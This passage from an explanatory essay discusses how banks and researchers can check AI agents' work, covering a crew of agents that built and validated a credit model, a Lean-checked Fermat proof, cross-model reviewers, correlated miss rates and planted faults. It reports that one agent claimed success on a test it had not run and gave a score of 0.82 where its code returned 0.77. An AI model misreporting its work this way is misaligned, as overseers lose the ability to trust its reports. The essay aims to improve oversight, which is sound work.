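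The crews had separate roles but used the same few language models, and the validating crew's judge was nearly a copy of the builders' judge. This falls short of the 2011 guidance's standard of effective challenge, at least if the two crews miss the same errors. A human expert also assigned each task and corrected the agents.

Okpala and colleagues judged the crew of AI agents that built the models mainly by the models' scores. On a set of 32,581 loans, the crew's model was 93.4% accurate, compared with 93.7% for a popular public solution and 92.9% for an automated modelling tool. A second crew, which validated the model, retrained it and got almost the same score. This crew also found that accuracy fell to 79.1% when the input data shifted, which is a useful warning for a lender. The researchers then checked the agents' code and results themselves.

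These measures show that the first crew could build a competitive model and that the second could carry out the steps of a validation. The researchers don't report planting any faults, so the measures don't show how many the second crew would miss. Retraining a model with the same settings may only reproduce its faults, and the modelling guide was AI-generated too. The researchers noticed that one public solution for detecting card fraud had let test data leak into training. Planting a similar mistake would have been a good way to test the validating crew.

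The published logs contain two smaller, unplanned tests. The agent assigned to try the model on altered data at first reported success without running the model on it, and the human expert noticed. After the correction, the code returned 0.77 for shifted data on a common measure of how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, but the agent's final report gave 0.82. The judge agent still praised the crew's proficiency. The mismatch may be a copying error, and the language models used, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, are far behind today's. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a bank would still need to measure how often they occur.

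### Where a proof checker does the work

In mathematics, a checker that isn't a language model can check AI agents' work at large scale. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), by Martin and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how 1,000 agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

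One agent led and 999 helped. They received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and 47 smaller results from an earlier computer-checked proof that had taken dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days. They claimed tasks and shared notes through a database, and submitted their work to a common code repository, where a grader checked it. The finished proof was a seventh as long as the earlier one, which had 13 million lines.

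No person has to read the proof's nearly two million lines to trust the result. Lean applies the same fixed rules to every step, whoever wrote it, so it rejects a mistaken step even if all 1,000 agents would miss the error. People still have to confirm that the statement and its definitions mean what they should, but those are far shorter than the proof.

Agents can misbehave while writing a valid proof, so Anthropic added separate safeguards. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed all the agents' actions offline. Unlike Lean, classifiers of this kind make mistakes, as auto mode's error rates show.

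Most agent-made components can't have a checker like Lean because nobody can state exactly what would make them correct. The parser comes closest, since a program can confirm that the figures add up. Analysts judge whether a footnote "hides debt", so a test of the footnote classifier can only estimate how often it agrees with them. A prompt is even harder to check, because whether it covers everything that matters about a borrower depends on facts that people may not have found yet.

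A bank can make more of the work checkable by changing what it asks for. If a subagent has to quote the passage behind each claim in its summary, software can confirm that the passage appears in the court filing. A language model or a person still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim and whether the summary leaves anything out.

### Making checks more independent

The most obvious remedy is to use a checker from a different model family. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by a different model caught 56.7%.

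However, the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors. Checks that agents run also need reliable records. Song had to discard one set of reviews because most of its text appeared word for word in the script that had saved the results, and nobody could confirm that it was the model's unedited output.

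A weaker checker may be worth adding if its mistakes are different enough. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. When two checkers have different miss rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂, the share of faults both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Suppose the bank's main checker misses 10% of faults. Adding a second checker that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.56 between their misses, leaves 6.0% of faults undetected. Adding one that misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.07, leaves 4.0%. But the weaker checker would probably raise more false alarms, and these correlations come from judging responses, so they may not hold for the bank's own faults.

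Hidden tests also make a check independent, by giving the checker a standard that the builder didn't write and can't see. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no outside specification can only check code against itself. If the credit agent's prompt never mentions guarantees, a reviewer that sees only the prompt and the summary may not notice that the summary leaves them out. Before the agent starts, the bank could list what every credit report must cover. For the classifier, analysts should label the hidden footnotes, because an AI that labelled them could build its own mistakes into the answer key.

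Planted faults let a bank measure how often its checkers miss the same things. Suppose it plants 200 faults, each checker misses 20, and 13 of those are the same. The joint miss rate is 6.5%, and the correlation is

(0.065 − 0.01) / 0.09 ≈ 0.61

With so few joint misses, the true joint rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%, but that range still excludes the 1% expected if the misses were independent. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones. If a language model invents those faults, it may leave out the kinds that language models tend to overlook, so the bank should include real mistakes from past reports.

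People can look for the remaining faults by auditing the checkers. Reviewing only the components on which checkers disagree would miss their shared mistakes, which are among the components that every checker has passed. These mistakes are also rare among approved components. If 500 of 10,000 components are faulty and two checkers jointly miss 6.4% of the faulty ones, about 32 faulty components pass. A random sample of 300 approved components would contain one of these on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would contain none.

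A human audit is therefore a poor way to estimate the joint miss rate, and planting faults is much more efficient. But an audit can turn up a kind of fault nobody thought to plant. When it does, the bank can plant variations of that fault, find out whether its checkers keep missing them, and recheck the components those checkers have already approved.
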